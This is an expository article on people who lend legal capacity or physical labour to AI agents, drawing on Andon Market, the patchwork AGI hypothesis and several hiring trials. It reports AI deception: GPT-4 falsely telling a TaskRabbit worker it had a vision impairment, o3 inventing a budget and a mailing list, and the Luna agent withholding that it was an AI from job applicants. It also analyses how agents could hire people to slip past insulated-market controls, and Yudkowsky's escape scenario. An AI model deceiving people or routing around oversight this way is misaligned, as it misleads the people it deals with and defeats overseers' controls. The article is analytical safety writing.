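# People Who Supply Legal Standing or Physical Action to AI Systems, Knowingly or Not

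## What it means for a person to be part of an AI system

Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 an AI agent was choosing the stock and setting the prices at Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. The company Andon Labs had signed the store's three-year lease, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had hired two full-time workers, formally employed by Andon Labs, who looked after the shop floor.

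An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a payment card. Agents have no bodies, and the law currently does not let them own property, sign a lease or answer a lawsuit in their own names. People and companies can supply the physical action and legal standing that agents lack. Andon Labs did so knowingly, but a person could also do so without knowing that an AI directs the work, or without knowing what the work is for.

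An AI agent is more than the language model inside it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research up to August 2026, describes the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, handles its credentials and turns its output into actions. E is the environment in which those actions have effects. U is the user or institution that delegates authority, roughly what lawyers call the principal, the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts. The model proposes a step, the harness carries it out, the environment returns a result, and the model uses that result to choose the next step. How capable a model is does not determine what it has the permission or credentials to do.

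A distributed AI system can consist of several agents, possibly with different owners, that together achieve what none of them does alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent searches for company filings and market news, another extracts figures from the filings, a third analyses the figures, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary.

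A human component is a person who performs a bounded task for an AI-directed project without setting its objectives. Some provide embodiment, meaning physical presence and action. Others provide legal capacity, the power to own property, enter contracts, hold accounts and licences, and sue or be sued.

People often call legal capacity "legal standing", but courts use "standing" more narrowly, to mean whether a particular claimant may bring a particular case. A woman with full legal capacity can own a house and sue her builder over it, but a court may still reject her case about a polluted river three hundred miles away because the pollution did her no harm. A child hurt in a car accident has suffered a harm, but in most places an adult has to bring the claim. Neither problem arises for an AI agent, because a court can't enter it as a claimant or defendant at all.

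### Supervisors and components

Many people work with AI systems without being components of them. An engineer who can halt an agent, or a manager who reads its plan and rewrites the goal, supervises it. A supervisor can change the objective and sees enough of the plan to judge whether a given step belongs in it. A component is given a narrow, defined task, such as photographing a door or signing on page four, and can do it well without knowing what comes next.

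Tomašev and colleagues point out that if people can help, "AI plus people" can achieve almost anything, and the claim that the AI did it becomes trivial. They answer that the scope of the help matters. If the agents delegate only narrow expert tasks or physical errands, and keep control of the objectives and the coordination, the collective still counts, in a weaker sense, as "patchwork AGI", their term for human-level general ability that first appears in a network of narrower agents. That seems the right place to draw the line, whatever one thinks of the larger hypothesis, because doing a physical errand for a project doesn't put a person in charge of it.

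The same person can both supervise an AI system and be part of it. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave the agent $100,000, the lease and the goal of turning a profit, so people set the overall goal and the agent decided nearly everything about how to pursue it. The owners were supervisors when they chose that goal, and they also supplied legal capacity when they put their company's name on the lease.

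A person's job title is a poor guide to whether they supervise an AI system or are part of it. Zhu and Cai warn against taking every human intervention as a sign that the system is not really an agent, and against the opposite mistake of taking a takeover button as proof that somebody is in control. For example, a manager might have such a button but see only approval requests, two hundred a day, each stripped of its context. He supervises the agent on paper, but in practice he is close to a component whose bounded task is to click "approve".

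Ordinary employees can also be components of a larger system, which is neither new nor wrong in itself. A warehouse picker does not set the company's objectives and has never seen its strategy. But some person chose those objectives, and the picker's questions can in principle reach that person. In an AI-directed project, the agent may have chosen the objective that matters, and there may be no person who has seen the whole plan.

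### What people can supply

Some of the things an agent lacks are engineering problems. Others would remain if engineering were perfect.

| What the person supplies | Kind of obstacle | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and senses | Technical | Robots and sensors good enough for the job |
| Presence at a place | Technical, except where a rule demands a human | Robots; for the exceptions, a new rule |
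| A verified identity | Legal | A change in who or what can hold an identity |
| A signature | Legal | A law that lets the agent bind itself |
| A professional licence | Legal | A licensing body willing to admit software |
| A bank account | Legal, including banks' own practice | New rules on customers, and banks that apply them |
| Ownership of a company | Legal | A law that lets software hold shares |

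AI systems plainly need people to act and perceive for them in the physical world. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an account of a Stockholm café, also an Andon Labs experiment, whose agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the agent suggested using a high-speed oven, the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The staff were supplying knowledge of the kitchen as much as labour. Robots may eventually take over much of this work, but they are not yet very reliable. Zhu and Cai conclude that robotics and automated laboratories have shown feasibility within limits, but have not shown that they can run unattended in the open world. The connections between agents and devices are improving, however. Zhu and Cai note that in August 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed a common driver layer through which agents could find and operate many kinds of programmable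 device.

When an AI system needs a person to be present, it is mostly for their legal standing. A robot can wait in a queue or look at a flat, but it cannot witness a will, because a witness is there to be able to swear later to what happened.

For the legal items, it is easy to confuse carrying out an act with meeting the legal requirement behind it. An agent can fill in the signature box on a lease, but the landlord still needs somebody to sue if the rent goes unpaid. A forged passport might get an agent's account through an identity check, but the agent would still have no identity of its own, and someone could discover the fraud. A model may pass the bar exam, but a licensing body needs a member it can discipline and strike off.

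A better model may overcome an AI agent's difficulty with a permit form, but training can't give the agent the legal power to hold the permit. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson blurred this distinction when he said that people helped the company's agent with signing the lease and that it "sometimes struggled" with legal matters like permits. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* relays his remark from NBC News.

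Money is the least clear-cut case. An agent with a payment card spends from an account held by a person or company, and that holder is the bank's customer. With cryptocurrency, an agent can control funds directly, because software can store a wallet's secret key and whoever has the key can move what is in the wallet. But the agent does not gain ownership that a court would defend, or an account that an ordinary employer or tenant can pay into. Similarly, one company can own another, which can own a third, but the chain of ownership usually ends with people.

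If robots improve and the law doesn't change, AI agents will need fewer people to act for them physically, such as couriers. They will still need at least as many people to sign legal documents, and may well need more, because a more capable agent has more uses for a contract such as a lease.

### Two things a person may not know

A person who supplies any of these things may know only who is directing the task, only what it is for, both, or neither.

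| | Knows what the task serves | Does not know what the task serves |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that an AI directs the task | An assistant restocks shelves in a shop that advertises its AI manager | A cyclist takes a job from an account labelled as an AI agent: photograph the front of a building, no reason given |
| Does not know that an AI directs the task | A caterer brings sandwiches to a staff meeting after emailing with "Sam from events", who is an AI agent | A driver moves a sealed parcel between two lockers for a delivery app, and an AI agent placed the order |

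An unknowing participant is anyone outside the top left cell. The term is very broad and does not imply harm. The driver's parcel almost certainly contains something ordinary, such as a pair of shoes. Couriers have always carried sealed parcels for strangers, and commerce would be impractical if they had to learn the purpose of each one. People have long done work without knowing its purpose, and this is mostly harmless, but not knowing whether there is a person on the other end of the conversation is newer.

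The table simplifies in at least two ways. First, one purpose can serve another. The caterer knows the sandwiches are for a meeting but not what the meeting is for. A workable rule is to ask about the purpose that would have changed the person's mind about taking part, although some cases will remain borderline. Second, the table groups people who were told nothing with people who were lied to. The cyclist was given no reason for the photograph. If the listing had falsely said "for an estate agent's brochure", he would be in the same cell but have a much stronger complaint.

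People can also move between cells. A driver who notices that ten parcels have gone to the same empty house in a month does not yet know what the deliveries are for, but he has begun to suspect he should ask.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea predates any system able to act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave an early version in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argued that a very fast mind could still be a great threat even if it could work machinery only as quickly as it could order human hands to move, because it would look for the shortest route to faster hands.

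Yudkowsky sketched one such route, in which the AI learns to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order. It then gets at least one internet user, "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story", to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which accepts instructions and builds better machines. Yudkowsky imagined the whole sequence taking about a week, after which the AI would no longer need people to do physical work for it.

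Yudkowsky's scenario is weak evidence about what AI systems will do, and he comes close to admitting it. He describes it as strictly something he is thinking of. Earlier in the same section, he warns that every added detail makes a story less probable, even though readers often judge it more probable. The scenario also depends mostly on molecular nanotechnology, which has no bearing on whether a stranger will mix vials for money.

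The stranger's place in the table depends on whether the AI has fooled, paid or blackmailed them. Someone it has fooled about the purpose belongs in the right-hand column. Someone it has paid could be in any cell. Someone it has blackmailed may know everything and do it anyway, so a person in the top left cell isn't necessarily willing. The laboratory staff who make the DNA and the courier who delivers it are also human components, though Yudkowsky mentions only the person with the vials in this step.

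Vitalik Buterin (2014) described a related but benign arrangement in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, while writing about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Buterin is a founder of Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that can also run programs. The article *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* traces the term to earlier discussion of decentralised autonomous corporations, which some enthusiasts believed needed no regulation.

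Buterin's ideal DAO exists on the internet, makes its own decisions in some way, holds its own capital and hires people for tasks the software cannot do. He describes it as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". He contrasts it with a fully autonomous agent, such as a computer virus, which could run without anyone knowing it exists. The hired humans are therefore part of what defines a DAO. Buterin's organisation keeps hiring people, whereas Yudkowsky's AI uses a person once so that it no longer needs people.

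Neither text covers the borrowing of legal capacity in much detail. Buterin treats the legal system as secondary even for decentralised organisations that people run, and suggests that blockchain-based property systems might let such organisations control vehicles, safety deposit boxes and buildings directly. Andon Market, by contrast, got its premises through a conventional lease in a company's name.

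Buterin sees a difficulty with his own formula. He writes that there is really no difference between people who make a decision and people who control all the information behind it. His example is Bitcoin, which he counts as a DAO, though barely. In 2013 two versions of its software accepted different transactions as valid, and the ledger split in two. The operators of the mining pools, the groups whose computers keep the ledger going, met in a chat room and agreed to back the branch that most users' software accepted. That branch overtook the other within six hours. People at the edges had taken over the centre, and the community accepted it. If an agent knows a stockroom only through what the staff type into a chat, the staff can likewise steer it a long way by choosing what to report, even though they do not set its objectives.

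## The theoretical case that such systems could be dangerous

Yudkowsky's scenario needs one extremely capable AI. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which describes how comparable abilities could arise without such an AI. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform.

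### How narrow agents could add up to a general system

The hypothesis starts from the uneven skills of AI models. A model can reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make a mistake on an easy one. Agents also have different strengths and weaknesses, because their developers give them different tools and surrounding software. An agent tuned to read company filings gets better at that task, often at the expense of others, so one agent's strengths can cover another's gaps.

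The work then has to reach the right agent. An agent that can't do a task well passes it to one with more skill or better tools. If there is none, it can split the task up or reframe it. Cost is another reason to pass work on. Tomašev and colleagues expect most buyers to find the best general model too expensive for everyday jobs and to choose cheaper specialists, which creates demand for software that assigns jobs to them.

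Agents can do all this only if they can find and understand one another, so the argument depends heavily on shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol already connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol connects them to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents themselves.

How fast this happens depends on transaction costs, meaning the expense and trouble of putting agents to work. While those costs stay high, companies use few agents and the network stays sparse. If common standards push the costs close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. General ability might build up slowly, or arrive suddenly when somebody adds a better coordinating agent. It might not need a coordinator, since agents could buy skills from each other. Tomašev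 and colleagues fear that nobody would notice at first, and suggest watching for signs such as groups of agents routinely solving tasks that no member could solve alone.

Each step is plausible, but together they don't quite establish generality. The agents that produced a financial report together did something none could do alone, but a large accounting firm can do that too, and it still can't perform surgery. A general network would have to cover nearly everything already, or be able to fill gaps as it met them. The hypothesis does not settle whether enough specialists will exist and work together, which is largely a question about markets.

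One of its premises is also out of date. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines a time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured in human experts' working time, that an agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate, often 50%. The source for the premise, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the model o3 at about 110 minutes. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. By March, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally, because the confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower bound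 is well above three hours.

AI's performance on work inside companies looks less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in practice. Models are particularly weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

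Software agents still lack some skills, but better training can supply those, unlike a body or legal capacity. Better models therefore weaken the case for a patchwork of software agents, since one good model may do the work of several specialists. They don't reduce the need for people, because adding software agents to a network doesn't give it anyone who can do physical work or be sued.

### When some of the parts are people

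Tomašev and colleagues discuss human participants in a single paragraph, where they address the worry that allowing human help makes the idea of a patchwork AGI trivial. They count a system that sends narrow or physical tasks to people as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense", but only if the agents remain "solely responsible" for setting the objectives and coordinating the work.

The word "solely" in the definition would exclude Andon Market, because its owners set the goal of making a profit, and nearly every agent in use today, because some person told it what to do. A looser reading would count systems in which people set the overall goal and agents choose the sub-goals. That fits the definition less closely but is more useful for thinking about danger, because an agent can do a great deal of harm with a badly chosen sub-goal.

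The paragraph also leaves out legal capacity. Signing a lease takes a minute and looks like a narrow task, but the signatory remains the tenant for three years, with a tenant's rights and debts. She could hand back the keys at a bad moment for the project, and she keeps that power throughout the lease even if she never uses it, whereas a courier's part ends at delivery.

### The danger argument

Tomašev and colleagues say that the hybrid case "introduces unique safety challenges for containment and oversight", and they leave it there. The worry can be put more exactly:

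1. People can remove the physical and legal limits on what AI agents do.
2. Splitting a project into narrow tasks hides its purpose from the people who do them.
3. No participant can stop a project whose purpose no participant can see.

If all three are true, a distributed AI system could complete a harmful project in the physical world, and none of the people whose help it needed would be in a position to stop it. This is only a possibility, and to predict that it will happen, one would also have to show that somebody or something is likely to set a harmful objective. That might be a criminal with an agent, or an agent that pursues an innocent goal by bad means.

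*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires a person gains the use of that person's physical abilities, such as driving a car, moving objects and dealing with other people face to face. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) notes that security theorists have assumed attackers must recruit accomplices through dark-web forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts, and that a marketplace where software can buy human labour removes much of the difficulty of recruiting them.

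The premise is sound only if "remove" is changed to "loosen". A hired driver can still get stuck in traffic or fall ill, and an agent that relies on somebody else's legal capacity needs that person's continued cooperation. Hiring people is also far from routine for software. Zhu and Cai found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and checking human workers across institutions. Still, looser limits are enough for many projects.

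Research on delegation gives the second premise some support. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe that tasks needing little background are easier to compartmentalise and hand to less trusted workers. They also borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations. It means the range of instructions that people carry out without much thought once they accept somebody's authority. Delivering a sealed parcel falls well inside a courier's zone. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero are concerned with AI models, each of which may pass a subtly harmful request down a chain without questioning it. If the last link is a person with an equally wide zone, that person will carry out the request.

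But splitting up a project also shows pieces of it to more people, any of whom might work out what it is for. Whether splitting makes discovery less likely overall depends on how many people see a piece and how likely each of them is to work out the purpose.

### An illustration: the yard full of drums

This example and its probabilities are invented. A factory owner tells an AI agent to cut the cost of waste disposal. The agent finds that the cheapest method is to rent a yard, fill it with drums of used solvent and stop paying the rent. It needs ten people to do this: a tenant, someone to collect the keys, someone to mend the fence, six drivers to carry one load each, and someone to sign the delivery notes.

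If one contractor does all ten jobs, he has a fair chance, say 0.5, of realising what is going on. If k people do one job each, and each independently recognises the purpose with probability q, the chance that nobody recognises it is (1 − q)^k.

| People (k) | Chance that each recognises the purpose (q) | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.50 |
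| 10 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Ten people hide the project better than the lone contractor only if q, each person's chance of understanding the project, is below about 0.067, the value at which (1 − q)^10 equals 0.5. Each person must therefore be less than one-seventh as likely to understand the project as the contractor was. The fence-mender easily meets that condition, but a driver who unloads solvent in an unstaffed yard, next to five earlier loads, probably has a better than 7% chance of wondering about it.

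The formula holds only if people's suspicions are independent, and often they won't be. The six drivers would probably all hear the same cover story, which may well fool all of them if it fools one. In the extreme case where all ten people see through the project together or not at all, a q of 0.1 leaves it hidden 90% of the time instead of 35%. Drivers who meet at the gate and compare notes would reduce the chance that it stays hidden.

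People who recognise the purpose may not report it. If ten people each have a 10% chance of recognising it (q = 0.1), and only half of those who do tell someone with the power to act, there is about a 60% chance that nobody raises an alarm. Dividing the work can therefore make a project much easier or much harder to conceal. A project made of generic errands is much easier to hide than one in which every load smells of solvent, so the second premise is true of some projects and false of others.

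The third premise is nearly true by definition, but it covers only the participants. People outside the project may still notice something. A neighbour may smell the solvent. The landlord will notice when the rent stops, although the drums will already be in the yard by then. The operator of a marketplace that carried all ten listings could see that they came from one account. Participants can also stop a project without understanding it, for instance by not turning up.

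In a harder version of the problem, even someone who read every agent's instructions would not find the purpose. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe "emergent collective agency", where a population of agents develops abilities or goals that no single agent has. In one experiment they cite, a researcher prompted agents to think about what other agents might do, and the agents organised themselves into goal-directed groups with stable roles that nobody had assigned. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which draws on the patchwork hypothesis, describes the resulting gap between checking each agent and checking the system they form. However, the experiment involved only AI agents, so it is weak evidence about groups that include people, and Reid and colleagues leave workplaces that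 mix people and agents to future work.

### Why people may act as a brake

A sceptic could argue the opposite, that the need for people is one of the better protections against harmful AI projects. People refuse, report, delay and fail, so an AI system that depends on them is slower and easier to catch than one that doesn't.

Failed steps alone could stop many projects. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, all ten succeed only 35% of the time. (The 90% is an assumption, not a completion rate measured in any marketplace.) Even if the ten people in the illustration had a q of only 0.02, the project would be completed without being recognised about 28% of the time, assuming the two risks are independent.

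If the agent can try each failed step once more, the chance of completing all ten rises back to about 90%. Retrying works after a missed collection, but not after a drum bursts on the motorway. Unreliable workers therefore hinder projects that allow only one attempt much more than projects made of repeatable errands.

Each refusal leaves another person who has seen the offer and could report it, even though the agent can easily message the next candidate. If four out of five people turn the job down, the agent has to approach about fifty to fill ten places. If each person approached has a 2% chance of recognising the purpose and reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 36%, compared with 82% if the first ten had all accepted. This seems to me the best argument the sceptics have, but it depends on people reporting what they refuse. If they just close the app, the agent loses only a little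 time.

Delay gives outsiders more time to notice a plan, and the people who take part in it can later serve as witnesses. If a factory owner hires ten people to get rid of solvent and it ends up in a river, the police can ask them who hired them. That risk should deter the owner, but it is less clear that it would deter an AI agent, which cannot be imprisoned.

The sceptic can add that a person usually directs the agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* is mostly a warning, but it acknowledges that human users generally give agents the tasks that the agents then pass to hired workers. If so, most cases are human wrongdoing or carelessness with a new tool, and somebody can switch the agent off. That is a reasonable description of most agents today.

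However, a person can own an agent without watching what it does. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an average of nearly ninety each. Reid and colleagues treat the figure as evidence of fabricated identities, so many of these agents may have done very little, but an owner with ninety busy agents would not read many of their job listings. They also raise the possibility of agents with no accountable principal, either because somebody set them up that way or because they outlived the person who ran them.

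The last sceptical point is that the worry is temporary because robots may make human components unnecessary. That may be right about couriers, but a robot still can't be the tenant of the yard. The point also conflicts with the rest of the sceptic's case. If people hold back harmful projects, replacing them with robots removes that restraint.

### Insulated markets and the people outside them

The first measure Tomašev and colleagues propose to contain the risk is insulation. Agents would trade with one another in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure. Information would come in through vetted gateways, and a person would check each payment, message or piece of running code before it could affect anything outside.

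Completely insulating the market would be safest, but the market is valuable only if it can affect the world. Every channel that lets it do so could also let something harmful out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem, and they propose a boundary with openings that operators define, monitor and guard. They also propose a tamper-proof log of what each agent does and automatic "circuit breakers" that slow or halt trading when activity looks dangerous. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would carry an identifier tied to a verified human or corporate owner.

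This design is harder to apply when an agent hires people. In the illustration, only a message to a driver and a modest payment cross the boundary, and a human checker would have little reason to block either. The harm happens later, on a road where the market has no gateway. The driver has no agent identifier, keeps no tamper-proof log, and may give the job to someone else. Zhu and Cai make the general point that an agent can get around the technical boundary of its own software by buying physical presence or access that depends on a person's identity.

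The checker's position is not much better than the driver's. If he sees one request at a time, he sees a narrow task without its context, and the calculation about the ten workers applies to him as well. If he saw all ten requests on one screen, he would know roughly what the lone contractor knew. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a highly capable system might manipulate human checkers or send them more requests than they can properly read.

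For now, an agent may not have to get past a checker. Reid and colleagues describe OpenClaw, open-source software released in January 2026. Its agents check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems on the open web, where there is no register of approved counterparties. An agent working there can look for a driver directly.

The proposal treats people mainly as owners and overseers of agents. A market operator could extend it by treating each hire as a separate exit and recording which project the task belongs to and who finally did it. This would have helped with the drums, but it would also put many ordinary deliveries on record. Somebody would have to decide whether catching the rare bad project justifies recording everyone's parcels.

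## Trials in which AI agents recruited and hired people

Between 2023 and 2026, AI agents in several trials asked people for help and usually got it. An organisation set up each agent, paid its costs and often stepped in when it got stuck. What a trial shows about AI agents therefore depends on which steps the agent took and which the staff took for it.

### The TaskRabbit worker, 2023

The best-known case involved an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model replied that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment.

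OpenAI published the exchange in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company had given early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without help. The report includes only a few lines of the conversation, so a reader could easily conclude that the model came across a CAPTCHA and had the idea of hiring somebody.

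*The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' own account of the test, shows that the idea of hiring a person came from the researchers. They told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use a paid CAPTCHA-solving service called 2Captcha, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a phone number, a debit card with $250 on it, and a fake name, Mary Brown. The model had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked on its behalf, described each page to it in text, and was fairly forgiving when its commands were unclear.

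Within that set-up, the model wrote a job description offering $20, picked a worker from the list and sent him the details he needed. He soon reported that the account was ready. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA. It planned to hand the puzzle to a second copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher deleted that step and wrote in its place that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

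The model then went back to the chat and sent the worker a screenshot, and he solved the puzzle. The website then showed another puzzle, and that was when he asked about the robot. He accepted the answer and solved the second puzzle, and the model gave him five stars and a 10% tip. By the time it submitted his solution, the CAPTCHA had timed out. The researcher didn't want to bother the worker again and ended the run, so the model never got into the account.

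*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which looks back on the test, describes heavy human scaffolding but concludes that the model itself chose to lie about having a vision impairment. The critic thinkingaides, in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, puts more of the blame on the researcher, who could have stopped the run when the model forgot that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs. The researcher's edit sent the model back to the conversation in which it lied, but nobody wrote the lie for it. However, the deception had begun before the model sent its first message. The worker had greeted it as Mary, the name the researchers had supplied, and an honest answer would have meant dropping that identity.

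The worker knew what he was doing, and the job description explained what 2Captcha was for, but he didn't know that the job was for an AI or part of a safety test.

In preliminary experiments that did not include the final model, ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. ARC Evals let people help with obstacles that seemed trivial because, it explained, it wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond those of the models available at the time. In its next study, it changed an agent's behaviour only to get past refusals.

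Agents now need people less for solving CAPTCHAs. *HLL*, a benchmark published in June 2026, tested agents on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, had a high success rate on clean web pages but still made mistakes when it had to pick icons in order or rearrange a board. Most of the other agents were far less reliable. The 2023 test involved a technical obstacle that better models are increasingly able to overcome. In the later trials, agents mostly needed people for other kinds of help.

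### A story in Dolores Park, 2025

AI Village is a public experiment in which several AI agents, each with its own computer and internet access, work for about two hours a day and talk in a group chat that visitors can join. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the staff let the agents choose their next goal, and the agents proposed writing an interactive story. The staff hinted that this was a little unambitious, so the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people.

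The event took place on 18 June 2025 in Dolores Park, San Francisco. The recap gives attendance as 23, and AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, gives about 25. In *Primary Hope*, the host, Schiavo, writes "20-odd" in one place and "25 or so" in another. Only the recap's figure looks like an actual count, and the others are compatible with it.

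The two lengths given for the project, 26 and 33 days, measure different things. The timeline's 33 days cover everything from the kickoff in mid-May to the event. The recap uses 26 days for the period in which the agents were emailing venues. The timeline has the staff ending the venue search on day 70 of the Village, which was the project's twenty-sixth day. (The recap elsewhere says day 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, so the exact day is uncertain.)

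In those 26 days, three agents sent a total of eight emails to venues. OpenAI's model o3, which was mainly responsible for finding a venue, had made up a budget, and the agents found out that they had no money only after one venue quoted $7,500. Other venues required permits, charitable status or more notice than the agents could give. In the end the staff told them to stop looking, pick a public park and not apply for a permit. This saved the event, but it also meant that the agents no longer needed money or the legal capacity to sign an agreement.

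The agents also spent four days looking for a mailing list that didn't exist. O3 had mentioned a list of 93 contacts, the others recorded it in their memories as fact, and all four searched for it while several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. According to AI Digest's timeline, o3 reported the digital fingerprints of the missing files. The other agents adopted and prolonged o3's mistake, whereas the patchwork hypothesis predicts that one agent's strengths will cover another's gaps.

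The agents had much more success finding people. Two days before the event, they discovered that eight people had signed up. The staff had promised to provide someone to run the livestream but left the agents to find a host. Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed. Meanwhile, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had posted a request on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo had answered it.

Schiavo was not a typical member of the public, as she had been working with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. She says she volunteered mostly out of curiosity, and partly because she thought it might be useful to have examples of people responding kindly to harmless requests from AI agents. An email from "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" explained what she would have to do, so she knew that an AI was directing the task and what the task was for.

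She read the story aloud, counted the votes on how it should continue, and brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection because the park has poor mobile coverage. She received the slides at 6:08 pm for an event due to start at 7:00 pm. When one of the audience's choices led to a part of the story that made no sense, she reported it in the chat and the agents fixed the slides. They tried to thank her with a pizza but couldn't order one without a credit card. Members of a running club walked over with leftover pizzas just then, and everyone found the coincidence rather eerie.

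Most of the audience were people Schiavo knew or others interested in AI safety, so the turnout is weak evidence of how strangers would respond to the same invitation. Her account is more useful as evidence about persuasion. The agents had called her their "PRIMARY HOPE" in their notes. Schiavo tries hard not to attribute feelings to AI systems and doubts that the flattery was intentional, but she admits that it boosted her ego.

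When Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked the staff to phone a library, a visitor to the chat also volunteered, offering within ten minutes to make the call instead. Other visitors wasted the agents' time by asking for emails about budgies. Asking for help in public attracts both kinds of visitor, and the AI Village agents had trouble telling them apart.

### A shop in San Francisco, 2026

At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease and a $100,000 budget, an AI agent called Luna hired people for paid jobs. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs had already tried a smaller version of this arrangement. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in company offices, for which agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. The agents could ask the company's staff to order items or restock a machine for a fee.

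Luna found painters for the shop on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them, according to the company's launch post, which Slashdot quotes. It also advertised for shop staff. Claw Times, a minor outlet relaying the same post, reports that within five minutes of starting, Luna had set up profiles on job sites, written a job description and uploaded the company's articles of incorporation to get the listings published. More than 100 people applied. Luna interviewed about 20 of them by video call with its camera off, and turned some away for lack of retail experience.

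The agent was well able to write a job advert, but it could get the advert published so easily because a registered company backed it and had supplied the articles of incorporation.

Luna told applicants it was an AI "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it", according to Andon Labs' website, as quoted by Good Morning America. When the staff questioned this, Luna replied that mentioning it in a job listing would confuse candidates and probably put off good ones. This was better than GPT-4's answer in 2023, since an applicant who asked could find out. But people seldom think to ask whether an interviewer is human, and Luna kept quiet because some applicants would have cared. Felix Johnson, whom Luna hired, had been wary because of AI scams, according to Moneywise.

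Andon Labs formally employed the workers and guaranteed their pay. Fortune quotes the company's statement that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", to which it added "For now." Co-founder Lukas Petersson said that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease, although Moneywise reports that the company's staff still approved significant purchases. The shop's website called Andon Market San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and listed Luna as its owner, but in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said that the shop belonged entirely to Andon Labs Inc.

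Luna was much less reliable at running the shop than at hiring its staff. It scheduled nobody to work on the second day and placed large orders that the shop didn't need, including the candles in Bloomberg's headline. It did supervise the staff somewhat. According to RetailWire, Luna added stricter phone rules to the employee handbook after seeing a worker on their phone during a quiet hour.

### The dismissal

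Some months later, Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human employee for the first time. The worker confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires. He had worked part-time and was one of three people Luna had hired. This is consistent with earlier reports of two full-time staff if he was the third.

According to the company's records, the worker had been late for 17 of his 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, as The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* explains. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People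 at the company reviewed the legal and ethical issues, then carried out the dismissal.

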